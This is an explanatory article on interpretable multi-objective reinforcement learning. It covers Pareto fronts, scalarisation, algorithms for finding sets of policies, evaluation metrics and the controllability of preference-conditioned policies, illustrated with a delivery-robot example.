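# Interpretable multi-objective reinforcement learning: policies that expose trade-offs between objectives

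## Several rewards instead of one: the setting

Multi-objective reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to do well on several measures at once, such as speed and energy use, with a separate reward for each. The measures usually conflict. A robot that drives faster uses more energy, for example, so there is rarely a single best way for it to behave, and somebody has to choose among the options. Researchers who want these systems to be interpretable look for ways to show people the options and explain why each one scores as it does on the different measures.

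Most of the vocabulary comes from two texts. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014; first published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in 2013, with the open copy dated 2014) brings together a fragmented literature and examines when a problem needs several rewards. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021; published in a journal in 2022) turns the same ideas into advice for people who build systems.

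### One reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent is the program that learns, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each moment the environment is in some state. For a delivery robot, the state might consist of its position, its battery charge and the traffic around it. The agent picks an action, such as turning left or speeding up, then the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. A policy is deterministic if it always picks the same action in a given state, and stochastic if it gives each action a probability.

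The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a table of probabilities for moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function, a probability for each starting state, and a discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. Training aims at the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards:

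R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives on the third step counts for 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. A γ closer to 1 gives distant rewards more weight. When a task has a definite end, as a single delivery run does, designers often drop the discount and add up the rewards. The same policy can meet green lights one day and red ones the next, so the "expected" return is the average over these chance outcomes.

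With a single reward, policies are easy to compare because each has one expected return from the start state, and a higher return is better. Several policies may tie for the highest return, but by that measure a user loses nothing by getting one of them rather than another.

### A reward for each objective

A multi-objective Markov decision process is the same model, except that the reward function returns a list of numbers, one for each objective. An objective is a quantity that the agent earns reward for, with its own reward signal. The policy's vector return, V = (V₁, V₂, …), lists the expected total reward over time for each objective.

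The delivery robot receives one reward for speed and another for energy saved, and higher is better for both. Its route has five street segments, and rewards are not discounted. The Fast policy drives hard, earning (2, 0.2) per segment and (10, 1) in total. Steady keeps a moderate pace, earning (1, 1) per segment and (5, 5) in total. Frugal crawls and coasts, earning (0.2, 2) per segment and (1, 10) in total. Wasteful repeatedly speeds up and brakes needlessly, earning (0.8, 0.8) per segment and (4, 4) in total.

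One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Steady dominates Wasteful because it scores 5 on both objectives and Wasteful scores 4 on both. None of Fast, Steady and Frugal dominates another. Fast is 5 points ahead of Steady on speed but 4 behind on energy, Steady is 4 ahead of Frugal on speed but 5 behind on energy, and Fast is 9 ahead of Frugal on speed but 9 behind on energy. An owner who likes more speed and more saved energy therefore has no reason to pick Wasteful, however she weighs the two, but could sensibly choose any of the other three, depending on her preferences.

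The Pareto set consists of the policies that no other policy dominates, here Fast, Steady and Frugal. The Pareto front consists of their vector returns, (10, 1), (5, 5) and (1, 10). *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) and *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) use the terms this way, but the survey and the guide both apply "Pareto front" to the policies themselves. The distinction matters for interpretability because a person who looks at the front sees pairs of numbers and none of the driving that produced them.

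The example assumes that these four policies are the only ones available and that the owner will not accept a mixture of them. If she tossed a fair coin each morning to choose between Fast and Frugal, her average would be (5.5, 5.5), which is better than Steady on both objectives. Whether mixtures are acceptable depends on the task. Hayes and colleagues give the example of medical treatment, where patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine.

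### Turning the vector back into one number

A scalarisation is a function that turns a vector return into a single score. The common kind is linear, which multiplies the return on each objective by a preference weight and adds up the results. The weights are non-negative and sum to one. An owner with weights of 0.6 on speed and 0.4 on energy gives Fast a score of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4.

| Policy | Speed | Energy saved | Score at weights (0.6, 0.4) | Score at weights (0.3, 0.7) |
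|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 1 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| Steady | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Frugal | 1 | 10 | 4.6 | 7.3 |
| Wasteful | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Designers so often merge the rewards before training because a linear score gives the same answer whether one applies the weights at each step or to the final totals. Fast earns 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 1.28 on each segment, which again makes 6.4 over five segments. A designer can therefore merge the rewards at every step and give the result to any standard algorithm.

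Other scalarisations lack this property. Suppose the owner judges a run by the lower of its two totals. A run that earns (4, 0) in its first half and (0, 4) in its second has a total of (4, 4), which she scores at 4. If she scores the halves separately, each gets 0. Standard algorithms depend on rewards that add up, as Roijers and colleagues point out. A designer who knows exactly what the owner wants therefore still can't use a score like this one in them directly.

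### What a fixed weighted sum hides

Suppose the designer chooses weights of 0.6 and 0.4, trains the robot and delivers it. The owner receives Fast and sees a quick robot that drains its battery. She doesn't learn that by giving up half the speed she could have saved five times as much energy, because nobody trained Steady. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, she would have received Frugal and known just as little about the other two.

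No choice of weights would have selected Steady. If w is the weight on speed, Fast scores 1 + 9w and Frugal scores 10 − 9w. One of those is always at least 5.5, while Steady always scores 5. Steady is on the Pareto front but outside the convex coverage set, a set of policies that contains a best one for every choice of weights. An owner who would have liked a balanced robot will therefore never be offered one, however many weights the designer tries.

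Designers usually try new weights anyway. Hayes and colleagues describe them assigning rewards and penalties, training the agent, watching the result, adjusting the numbers, and repeating until the behaviour is acceptable. They call this a "semi-blind manual process" because it stops at the first tolerable policy, without showing how much better the untried ones were. The size of a weight change is also a poor predictor of its effect. In the robot example, moving the speed weight from 0.6 to 0.9 changes nothing, while moving it from 0.51 to 0.49 replaces Fast with Frugal and cuts speed from 10 to 1.

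As a real example, they cite two studies of a wet clutch (a clutch that runs in oil), in which a learning controller had to make it engage both quickly and smoothly. The earlier study combined both goals into one reward and got acceptable results. The later one tried several scalarisations with various settings, and some of the resulting policies were better than the earlier study's. The comparison supports the complaint about stopping too soon, but it doesn't show whether a person shown the alternatives would have chosen well among them.

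Their other objection is that an engineer who sets the weights makes a choice that belongs to the decision maker, the person or group who chooses among the policies and is responsible for the choice. For a reservoir controller, the decision maker is the government, and the engineer is guessing how much irrigation it would give up to lower the risk of a flood.

Combining objectives into one reward also makes it harder to find out afterwards what went wrong. Hayes and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a robot that smashes a vase and an owner who asks why it did not swerve. An agent trained on a single reward could report that swerving had a value lower by 3.451, which is of little use to the owner. With separate objectives, it could report that swerving would have nearly eliminated the risk to the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5%. The agent may have overestimated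 the danger to the dog, or it may have estimated the danger correctly but given it too much weight relative to the vase. The owner could not distinguish these two faults from a single number.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, put forward the opposing view, the "reward hypothesis", that everything people mean by goals comes down to maximising the expected sum of one reward signal. Roijers and colleagues reply that even if several rewards can in principle be converted to one, somebody has to do the conversion, and they describe three situations in which this goes badly.

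- The weights may be unknown at training time. A city's transport system has to balance travel time against pollution, and the price of pollution credits changes daily. Computing a new plan for every price may be infeasible, whereas a stock of policies prepared in advance lets the operator look up the best one each morning.
- The weights may never become known. A new train line would speed up travel and spoil a beautiful view, and the committee in charge cannot put a figure on the view or agree among themselves.
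- The weights may be known and the scalarisation not linear, which is the trouble with adding up described above.

The committee's case matters most for interpretability. The survey concedes that one could price the view by the fall in nearby house prices, but argues that setting weights beforehand forces people to judge hypothetical trade-offs, which can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. For example, a robot's owner may find it easier to choose among (10, 1), (5, 5) and (1, 10), which are outcomes she could have, than to say whether speed is worth one and a half times as much as energy.

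A single reward that combines the objectives in a weighted sum gives an owner the right robot if the owner is sure of the weights, say 0.6 and 0.4, and will still hold them next year. Many owners don't have such fixed preferences. Yang and colleagues observe that the preferred trade-off can shift over time, for example from fast movement when energy is plentiful to careful movement when it runs short. A designer could retrain for every new set of weights, but Liu and colleagues consider that unacceptably inefficient when the goal is a dense picture of the front.

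### What a person can ask

"Explain the trade-off" can mean several things, and a good answer to one of them may be no answer to another.

1. Which trade-offs are available? For the robot the answer is the Pareto front, three pairs of numbers. (With thousands of policies a person needs help to read the front, and researchers need measures of how good a set of policies is.)
2. Which trade-off does this policy make? Fast makes (10, 1), and compared with Steady it gains 5 in speed for a loss of 4 in saved energy.
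3. How do its actions bring that trade-off about? Perhaps Fast sprints between junctions, brakes late and takes the steep short cut. Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, have an example from a simulated running robot, in which long leaps raise speed and use more energy, while short strides save energy and cost speed.

An owner can know the whole front without knowing that Fast gets its speed by cutting across a school playground, since neither reward measures that. An engineer could also trace every action Fast takes and still be unaware that Steady exists.

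The question of which trade-offs are available arises only in the multi-objective setting. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers, most of them about agents with a single reward, and sorted them by whether they explain a whole policy, a particular sequence of events, or a single action. All three kinds of explanation take one policy as given. That is reasonable when there is one best score to aim for, but it leaves out the step where the robot's owner has to choose a trade-off.

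### Built in or added afterwards

Researchers also sort explanations by when they come about. A system is interpretable by design, or intrinsically, if a person can follow it as it runs, for instance because the policy is a short list of rules. An after-training, or "post-hoc", explanation comes from applying a separate method to a finished policy, typically a neural network that nobody can read. Another common distinction is between global explanations, which describe the policy's behaviour as a whole, and local ones, which account for a single decision.

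The two distinctions are independent, and Rosero's *Explainable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* gives examples of all four combinations. For the robot, a small decision tree that controls the motors ("if the charge is below 30%, take the flat road") is global and built in. Reward decomposition, in which the agent keeps a separate estimate for each reward and can show these estimates for the turn it is about to take, is local and built in. A reel of telling moments that an engineer compiles from finished runs is global and produced afterwards. A statement that the robot would have turned right if the battery had been fuller is local and also produced afterwards.

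Designers who insist on readable policies restrict themselves to simple structures, which may perform worse. Those who explain a policy afterwards can keep the powerful network, but their explanation may not be true of it. This problem is clearest with a surrogate policy, a readable policy trained to imitate the opaque one, because studying the surrogate teaches a person about the original only as far as the imitation is accurate. Saulières lists 54 works under policies with a readable form of their own and 34 under surrogates, so neither approach is marginal.

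Separate rewards do not by themselves make policies interpretable. The vector returns of a Pareto set of neural networks show which trade-offs are available, but not how each policy achieves its own. Rosero holds that having several objectives makes an agent's behaviour harder to explain, though others dispute this. There are still few interpretability methods for this setting. According to Rajapakse and colleagues, most of them either decompose the reward or help a user select a policy, and few explain how a policy's behaviour produces its trade-off.

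## What a Pareto front shows and what it leaves out

The robot's Pareto front lists Fast at (10, 1), Steady at (5, 5) and Frugal at (1, 10). An owner can rely on it if the list is complete, the numbers are accurate and she cares only about average returns. In practice, a learning algorithm has to find the policies and estimate their returns, and many algorithms would never find Steady.

### Policies that no weights select

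No weights select Steady. A coin toss between Fast and Frugal averages (5.5, 5.5), which scores higher than Steady under any weights. That score is halfway between the scores of Fast and Frugal, so at least one of them also beats Steady. The same argument applies to any policy that a mixture of others dominates.

*Thinking in Trade-Offs* (Röpke, 2026) defines the convex coverage set this way, as the policies that no mixture dominates. Its example is a traffic signal that balances delay against a safety score out of 10. Delay is counted in negative minutes, so higher is better. Three settings score (−10, 9), (−8, 7) and (−9, 7.5). None dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. But an even mixture of (−10, 9) and (−8, 7) averages (−9, 8), which is safer than (−9, 7.5) for the same delay. The (−9, 7.5) setting is therefore outside the convex coverage set, like Steady in the robot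 example. Researchers call a stretch of the front concave if it dips below the straight line between its neighbours, as it does at Steady.

If the owner is willing to choose between policies by coin toss, she can do at least as well on average without Steady, because a biased coin can give her any average on the line between (10, 1) and (1, 10). She needs the whole Pareto set if she wants one fixed policy. Röpke prefers fixed, deterministic policies where people have to interpret a system or depend on its safety.

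The front also depends on which policies the designer allows. In another of Röpke's examples, an agent can collect a package for a reward of (3, 0) or deliver one for (0, 3), and both actions lead back to the same state. A deterministic agent without memory must always collect or always deliver, which gives (30, 0) or (0, 30) with a discount factor of 0.9. If the agent can remember what it has already earned, it can alternate and get about (15.8, 14.2) on every run. A gap in the middle of a front may therefore be due to a restriction on the policies rather than to the task.

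### Average returns and single runs

In every run of the coin toss, the robot is either fast and wasteful or slow and economical. Whether that matters depends on the owner's utility function (the scalarisation that represents her preferences) and on when she applies it.

Suppose her utility is the lower of the two totals. If she applies it to the average return, the coin toss is worth 5.5 and Steady is worth 5, so she should toss the coin. If she applies it to each run and then averages, the coin toss is worth 1, because the lower total is 1 whichever way the coin lands. Steady is still worth 5. Researchers have a name for each criterion, where R is the vector of totals from one run, u is the utility function and E means the average over chance outcomes:

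- Scalarised expected returns (SER): u(E[R]), the utility of the average.
- Expected scalarised returns (ESR): E[u(R)], the average of the utilities.

With a weighted sum, the two criteria always give the same score. At weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the coin toss scores 6.4 on a fast day and 4.6 on a frugal one, which averages 5.5, the same as the score of (5.5, 5.5). The criteria can give different scores when the utility function is not linear.

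SER suits an owner who runs the robot hundreds of times and cares about the yearly totals, while ESR suits someone who gets only one run or has to accept the result of each run. Röpke describes a patient choosing between two treatments, scored on effectiveness and comfort. Treatment A gives either (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and treatment B always gives (0.45, 0.45). The patient wants both, so her utility is the product of the two scores. A averages (0.5, 0.5), which dominates B, so a Pareto front of these two treatments contains only A. But A always gives her a utility of 0, while B gives her 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025. Steady is on the robot's front, but the patient's best treatment is missing from hers, and a better search for Pareto-optimal policies would not add it.

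### Keeping the whole distribution

One remedy is to store each policy's return distribution, which lists the vector returns the policy can produce and the probability of each. For the coin toss, the distribution contains (10, 1) and (1, 10), each with probability one half, but not their average, (5.5, 5.5).

An algorithm must then discard bad distributions without knowing the person's utility function. Röpke sets a threshold on each objective and compares two policies by the chance that a run ends at or below all the thresholds at once. If policy A's chance is never higher than policy B's, whatever the thresholds, A has first-order stochastic dominance over B. He discards B if A also strictly dominates it on at least one objective taken alone. The remaining policies form the distributional undominated set.

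This test eliminates neither the coin toss nor Steady. With thresholds of 5 for both speed and energy, the chance of ending at or below both thresholds is 0 for the coin toss and 1 for Steady, which favours the coin toss. With thresholds of 10 for speed and 1 for energy, the chance is one half for the coin toss and 0 for Steady, which favours Steady.

Röpke proves that this set always contains the Pareto front. For two objectives, he also proves that it contains every policy that is optimal under ESR for people he calls multivariate risk-averse, meaning that an extra unit on one objective is worth no more to them when the other objective is already high. He describes them as preferring balanced outcomes, but the patient doesn't meet the condition. Her utility is a product, so extra comfort is worth more to her when the treatment is more effective. The lower-of-two-totals utility fails the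 condition for a similar reason. The second proof therefore doesn't cover the people who most obviously need the larger set.

The set can still help them in practice. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023), an earlier paper by Röpke and others, introduced an algorithm that learns the set by storing return distributions for every state and action and pruning the dominated ones. Röpke ran it on small, randomly generated problems and examined one of them for two hypothetical users. For the user whose utility was the product of the two returns, the best policy on the Pareto front scored 34.87 under ESR, compared with 49.59 for the best in the larger set. For the user who judged by the lower of the two returns, the scores were 5.37 and 6.49. The same policy was best for both users, and a display of the Pareto front would have left it out.

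The drawback is a much longer list of policies. On the largest problems, which had only 15 states and 4 actions, the algorithm took 17 hours on average and returned 639 policies, which few people could look through. About 3% of them were on the Pareto front. A stricter test of dominance takes more computation and discards fewer policies. Röpke says Cai and colleagues used this test in later work (*Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

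### How algorithms find a set of policies

**Repeated training**, which Liu and colleagues describe as the most widely used approach, runs a single-objective algorithm repeatedly with different weights. The designer records the vector return of each policy and discards any dominated policies at the end. For the robot, eleven runs with speed weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 would produce five copies of Frugal, five copies of Fast and, at 0.5, one or the other, so nine of the runs would be redundant.

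Alegre and colleagues reduce this waste with generalised policy improvement in *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023). The agent learns several policies and, for each one, predicts the vector return that would follow from each action. Given new weights, it scores all of these predictions and takes the action with the highest score, so it may follow different policies at different points. If the predictions are exact, the combined policy is at least as good under the new weights as every policy it draws on.

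Their GPI-LS algorithm combines this with the linear support rule for choosing weights. Training at speed weights of 1 and 0 produces Fast and Frugal. The higher of their two scores is lowest at a weight of 0.5, where they tie. A new policy could improve on them most there, so the algorithm trains at 0.5 next. It finds no policy that scores above 5.5, which proves that no other weights are worth trying. The algorithm has needed three training runs instead of eleven, but it still hasn't found Steady because it searches only for the convex coverage set. A variant, GPI-PD, also learns a model of the environment and trains on simulated experience.

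**Decomposition with sharing.** Training under different weights splits one problem into many single-objective ones, and similar weights often produce similar policies. Felten's *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) builds on this similarity in a framework named MORL/D. Its policies can be independent, share some layers of a neural network, or be combined in one network that takes the weights as an input (a preference-conditioned policy). They can also learn from one another's stored experience. Liu and colleagues use a "hypernetwork", a network that produces the parameters of a separate policy network for any weights. They train it to maximise the average weighted score over randomly drawn weights, so this training doesn't favour Steady either.

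**Divide and conquer.** To find policies like Steady, Röpke replaces the weights with targets. His algorithm, IPRO, maintains a map of the regions of objective space where undiscovered policies could still lie. For the robot, it would work as follows:

1. Maximise each objective separately. This gives Fast and Frugal, and shows that no policy can exceed 10 on either objective.
2. Search for a policy that earns more than 1 on both objectives. The search returns Steady.
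3. Rule out everything that Steady dominates, and everything that would dominate Steady. Two regions are left. One has speed between 1 and 5 and saved energy between 5 and 10, and the other has the ranges swapped.
4. Search each of these regions. Both searches fail, so the front is complete.

Each search is a single-objective problem, such as maximising the sum of the returns while requiring a minimum return on each objective. With exact searches, IPRO provably converges to the front, and at each stage it gives a limit on how far away any missing policy could be. Searches with neural networks aren't exact, however. If training fails to find a policy that exists, the algorithm wrongly closes off the region containing it and corrects the mistake only if a later discovery contradicts it.

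Röpke tested IPRO on Deep Sea Treasure, a standard benchmark in which a submarine trades the value of treasure (up to 124) against fuel, and whose front has concave stretches. He measured how far the points a method found would have to shift to reach any point it missed. The average over five training runs was 0 for two of the three versions of IPRO and 5.2 for GPI-LS. On Minecart, a mining task designed to have no concave stretches, GPI-LS did better, with 0.42 compared with 0.54 to 1.11 for the versions of IPRO. The method that gives the more complete front therefore depends on the front's shape, which nobody knows in advance.

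**Extraction after training.** All of these methods assume that the designer has several objectives in mind from the start. Thakar, Dixit and Tumer (2026), in *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control*, start from specialists that have each trained on a single objective. Their method, MAPEX, needs each specialist's policy, its stored experience and its critics, which are networks that predict the return of an action. It then fills in the front:

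1. Measure the policies' returns and pick a gap between neighbours on the front, with wider gaps more likely.
2. Set target weights that point at the middle of the gap. Between Fast and Frugal the middle is (5.5, 5.5), so the weights are equal.
3. Draw stored experience from each specialist in proportion to the weights.
4. For each stored action, use the critics to estimate how much better or worse it is on each objective than what the new policy would do, and combine these estimates with the target weights.
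5. Train the new policy to imitate the stored actions, with much more emphasis on those that come out well, and add it to the set.

On a simulated hopping robot, MAPEX needed about 100 samples to reach a given quality of front, while an evolutionary method called MOPDERL needed about 100,000 with the same specialists. MAPEX therefore used 0.1% as many samples, although the abstract gives the figure as 0.001%. The count also appears to leave out the test runs that measure each new policy's returns, which take five episodes of up to 750 steps. Thakar and colleagues acknowledge that because MAPEX imitates the specialists, it can't produce a skill that none of them tried, and that blending may fail if the specialists behave very differently, for example if one walks and the other crawls. They tested it only with two objectives.

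### Scoring a set of policies

To compare such methods, researchers reduce each set of policies to a number, usually one of three.

Hypervolume is the size of the region the set dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. With (0, 0) as the reference point, Fast covers a 10 × 1 rectangle and Frugal covers a 1 × 10 rectangle. The rectangles overlap in a square of area 1, so together they cover an area of 19. Adding Steady raises the total to 35.

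Expected utility is the average score users get if their weights come from a stated distribution and each user receives the policy in the set that is best for their weights. If all speed weights are equally likely, half the users get Fast and half get Frugal, and the average is 7.75. Adding Steady doesn't change this average, because no user with a linear utility would pick it. But it would raise utility from 1 to 5 for users who judge a policy by the lower of its two totals.

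Thakar and colleagues define sparsity as the average straight-line distance between neighbouring points, and lower is better. Fast and Frugal are 12.7 apart, and adding Steady between them reduces the average distance to 6.4.

| Set of policies | Hypervolume from (0, 0) | Hypervolume from (−10, −10) | Expected utility | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, Steady, Frugal | 35 | 335 | 7.75 | 6.4 |
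| Fast, Frugal | 19 | 319 | 7.75 | 12.7 |
| Steady, Frugal | 30 | 280 | 6.39 | 6.4 |

With the reference point at (0, 0), keeping Steady and Frugal gives a larger hypervolume than keeping Fast and Frugal, but a lower expected utility. Moving the reference point to (−10, −10) reverses the hypervolume ranking, even though the policies haven't changed. Röpke warns that the reference point can distort results in this way. He also reports the maximum utility loss, which is the most any user from a given class would lose by choosing from the set instead of the true front.

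Sparsity is the easiest measure to misread because a set of policies can score well when they are bunched together. On a simulated swimming robot, Thakar and colleagues found that MORL/D had by far the best sparsity (2.9, against 30.0 for MOPDERL and 49.5 for MAPEX) but the smallest hypervolume (about 93,000, against 241,000 and 178,000). They call MAPEX's fronts competitive with those of the other two methods, but with equal training budgets, MAPEX had the worst sparsity in all five environments and never had the highest hypervolume.

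### Reading a displayed front

Suppose an owner sees a plot with Fast at one end, Frugal at the other and nothing between them. The gap may contain no policies. It may also contain one that the algorithm could not find because it searched by varying the weights on the objectives, or one that it could have found with better training. The plot looks the same in each case, so she needs to know which algorithm produced it and whether it searched the gap.

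Researchers often don't know the true front either, so benchmark scores can't always show whether an algorithm has missed part of it. For his utility-loss measure, Röpke pooled the final fronts from every run of every algorithm and used the result as the true front. The measure therefore wouldn't penalize any algorithm for a policy that all of them missed.

The points on a front are estimates. Thakar and colleagues measure each policy over five episodes. If the robot's speed total varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2, an average over five runs typically misses the true value by about 0.9. If training produced a hundred policies that were all really as fast as Steady, the luckiest would show a speed of about 7.2 instead of 5. A front made from these measurements would keep the lucky policy and drop most of the others, since it would seem to dominate them. Displayed fronts therefore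 tend to overstate how well their policies perform, and the bias grows with the number of candidates. Retesting the surviving policies on new runs would remove most of this bias. Error bars from the original runs would show the noise but would not correct for selecting policies that got lucky.

Even accurate averages can hide risk. If a new policy earned (5.5, 5.5) on every run, a plot of average returns would show it at the same point as the coin toss between Fast and Frugal. An owner who needs a tolerable result every day would have to see the returns of individual runs to tell the two apart.

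## Preference weights as a control for the user

Instead of picking a policy from a plot, an owner can state her preference weights and have a single policy adjust to them. This preference-conditioned policy takes the weights as an input, so the delivery robot could have a slider between speed and saved energy that the owner can move without retraining the policy. The slider is useful only if the owner understands what its positions mean and the robot responds to them, and researchers have found problems with both.

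### One network for every set of weights

The network that picks the robot's actions receives the current state as a list of numbers. To condition it on preferences, a designer can simply append the weights to this list. For training, de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, use a multi-objective version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm. For the robot, it would work as follows:

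1. At the start of each run, draw weights at random, say 0.7 for speed and 0.3 for energy.
2. Train a critic, which also receives the weights, to predict the remaining speed and energy totals separately.
3. For each action, estimate its advantage on each objective, which is how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted. Accelerating might have an advantage of +2 on speed and −1 on energy.
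4. Combine the advantages using the weights: 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1. The result is positive, so make accelerating more likely in that situation under those weights.

With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the same action scores 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, so training makes it less likely. The network learns to accelerate under some weights and coast under others.

A user can change the weights during a run. In a game of Tetris lasting about a minute, de las Heras Molins and colleagues started with equal weights on dropping pieces quickly and clearing several lines at once. Halfway through, they moved all the weight to rotating pieces. After a short lag, which they attributed to the network's memory of earlier steps, the agent rotated pieces much more often.

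### Sliders that jump

If training with a weighted sum finds the best policy for every weight, the robot's slider only offers two policies, Frugal below a speed weight of 0.5 and Fast above it. At exactly 0.5, every mixture of the two has the same weighted score, so the weights don't determine which one the owner gets.

*A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) replaces the weighted sum with a smoothed version of the Tchebycheff score. The plain Tchebycheff score measures how far a policy falls short of the best possible value on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by that objective's weight, and takes the largest result, so a lower score is better. For the robot, the best possible value is 10 on both objectives. With equal weights, Steady scores 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, while Fast and Frugal each score 0.5 × 9 = 4.5. Steady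 therefore wins, although no choice of weights would make a weighted sum select it.

If the owner also accepts random mixtures of policies, moving the slider changes the averages continuously. A speed weight of w gives an average speed of 1 + 9w and average saved energy of 10 − 9w, so a weight of 0.6 produces (6.4, 4.6). The same weight in a weighted sum produces Fast, at (10, 1). The owner therefore needs to know the scalarisation to interpret a weight.

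Kubo and colleagues prove that under the smoothed score, each set of positive weights leads to exactly one vector return on the Pareto front. They also prove that the vector return changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the weights, as long as no weight gets too close to zero. The proofs cover problems with finitely many states and actions, solved exactly and with random choices allowed, but not neural networks.

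On eight benchmark tasks with a neural network, their method had an average rank of 1.75 among six methods on hypervolume, compared with 4.25 for the weighted sum. On expected utility, the average ranks were close (3.12 and 3.88), and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Neither measure shows whether the outcomes changed smoothly with the weights, so the experiments support the claim about coverage more than the claim about the slider.

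### What a weight means

The effect of a weight depends on the units used to score each objective, so the natural reading of a speed weight of 0.6, that speed matters somewhat more than energy, is wrong. Suppose an engineer starts recording saved energy in units one tenth the size, so every energy score is ten times higher. Fast now earns (10, 10) and Frugal earns (1, 100). With weights of 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for energy, Fast scores 10 and Frugal scores 40.6. An owner who had Fast now gets Frugal, although neither her values nor the way either policy drives has changed.

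The speed weight at which the choice switches from Frugal to Fast has moved from 0.5 to about 0.91. To restore her old preferences exactly, the owner would have to raise her speed weight from 0.6 to about 0.94. The exchange rate behind those preferences stays the same. In the old units, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 mean that one unit of speed is worth 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 units of saved energy, or 15 of the new, smaller units.

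Real reward scales can differ by much more than a factor of ten. De las Heras Molins and colleagues used, among other games, a multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA), in which two teams try to destroy each other's base. An agent receives 4.53 for destroying an enemy tower and about 0.0017 for a gain in experience, so at equal weights one tower is worth about 2,700 experience rewards. They kept the original reward sizes in training, so a user who set equal weights would have been asking for a very uneven balance.

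The usual remedy is to normalise each objective. Min-max normalisation subtracts the lowest value from each score and divides by the range, so that every objective runs from 0 to 1. Fast becomes (1, 0) and Frugal becomes (0, 1) whichever unit is used, and the weight at which the preferred policy changes returns to 0.5.

The result no longer depends on the units, but it now depends on the range. Suppose the engineer includes a policy that nobody would choose, which earns 1 for speed and −8 for energy. This stretches the energy range from 9 to 18 and moves the flip to about 0.33. A designer can avoid such shifts by fixing the limits in advance, as Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) do for a simulated walking robot in *One Policy, Many Styles*. Their limits are 0 to 800 watts for power, 0 to 20 centimetres for foot height and 0 to 40 centimetres for the distance between the feet. At equal weights,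 saving 80 watts counts as much as lifting the feet 2 centimetres higher. That exchange rate comes from the limits, and there's no reason to expect it to match a user's preferences.

Normalisation also makes small differences look large. If the fastest and slowest policies finished only a second apart, a weight of 0.5 would make that second count as much as the whole range of energy use. An owner can understand the slider better if it shows how much she gives up on one objective to improve another, in units she knows.

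### Measuring whether the policy responds

Even with sensible units, the network may not have learned to follow its weights. Controllability is how reliably a change in the weights produces the change in outcomes that the user asked for. The formal definition by de las Heras Molins and colleagues starts from the vector return V(w) that the policy produces when given weights w. A function f_d judges how well this return suits the weights on objective d. Controllability for that objective is the average over all possible weights:

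CO_d = E[f_d(w, V(w))]

The overall score is the sum of CO_d over the objectives. The definition leaves f_d open, but the proposed choice for linear weights is Spearman's rank correlation. It measures how well the ranking of the tested settings by their weight on an objective agrees with their ranking by the return on that objective. A value of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no relation and −1 means the order is reversed.

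Suppose speed weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 give speeds of 1, 4, 3, 8 and 10. Only the second and third results are out of order, so the Spearman rank correlation between weight and speed is 0.9.

Hypervolume can't reveal a faulty slider because it depends only on the set of outcomes, not on which weights produced them. Suppose someone wires the robot's slider backwards, so that a high speed weight gives Frugal and a low one gives Fast. The set of outcomes and its hypervolume of 19 stay the same. Expected utility also stays at 7.75, because the usual definition assumes each user gets their best policy in the set. But people using the backwards slider would always get the worse of the two policies for them, and their average utility would be 3.25.

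*On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026) defines expected utility by what the policy does under each user's weights, as do Huang and colleagues. This definition would detect the backwards slider, but a strong policy that ignores its weights can still score higher than a weaker one that follows them.

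To test the measures, de las Heras Molins and colleagues compared a preference-conditioned policy with two that didn't take the weights as input. One was an ordinary PPO policy trained on a single reward, and the other was trained with the multi-objective algorithm. They trained 30 agents of each kind on each of three games, picked the best runs and tested them with 30 evenly spaced sets of weights. A useful measure of control should at least distinguish the conditioned policy from the other two.

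| Game | Hypervolume: PPO | Hypervolume: conditioned | Expected utility: PPO | Expected utility: conditioned | Rank correlation, conditioned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOBA | 1.33 | 0.37 | 2.31 | 1.69 | experience 0.74, avoiding death 0.52, towers 0.06 |
| Snake | 1.17 | 1.02 | 1.99 | 1.97 | avoiding death 0.96, food −0.16, corpses −0.66 |
| Tetris | 0.13 | 0.43 | 5.68 | 5.82 | combos 0.87, quick drops 0.73, rotation 0.70 |

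On MOBA and Snake, the PPO policy scored higher on both standard measures even though nobody could steer it. Some earlier researchers compared weights with returns using cosine similarity, but this measure gave the two policies the same score on Snake (0.783). Sparsity ranked the conditioned policy worst in all three games because its outcomes were more spread out.

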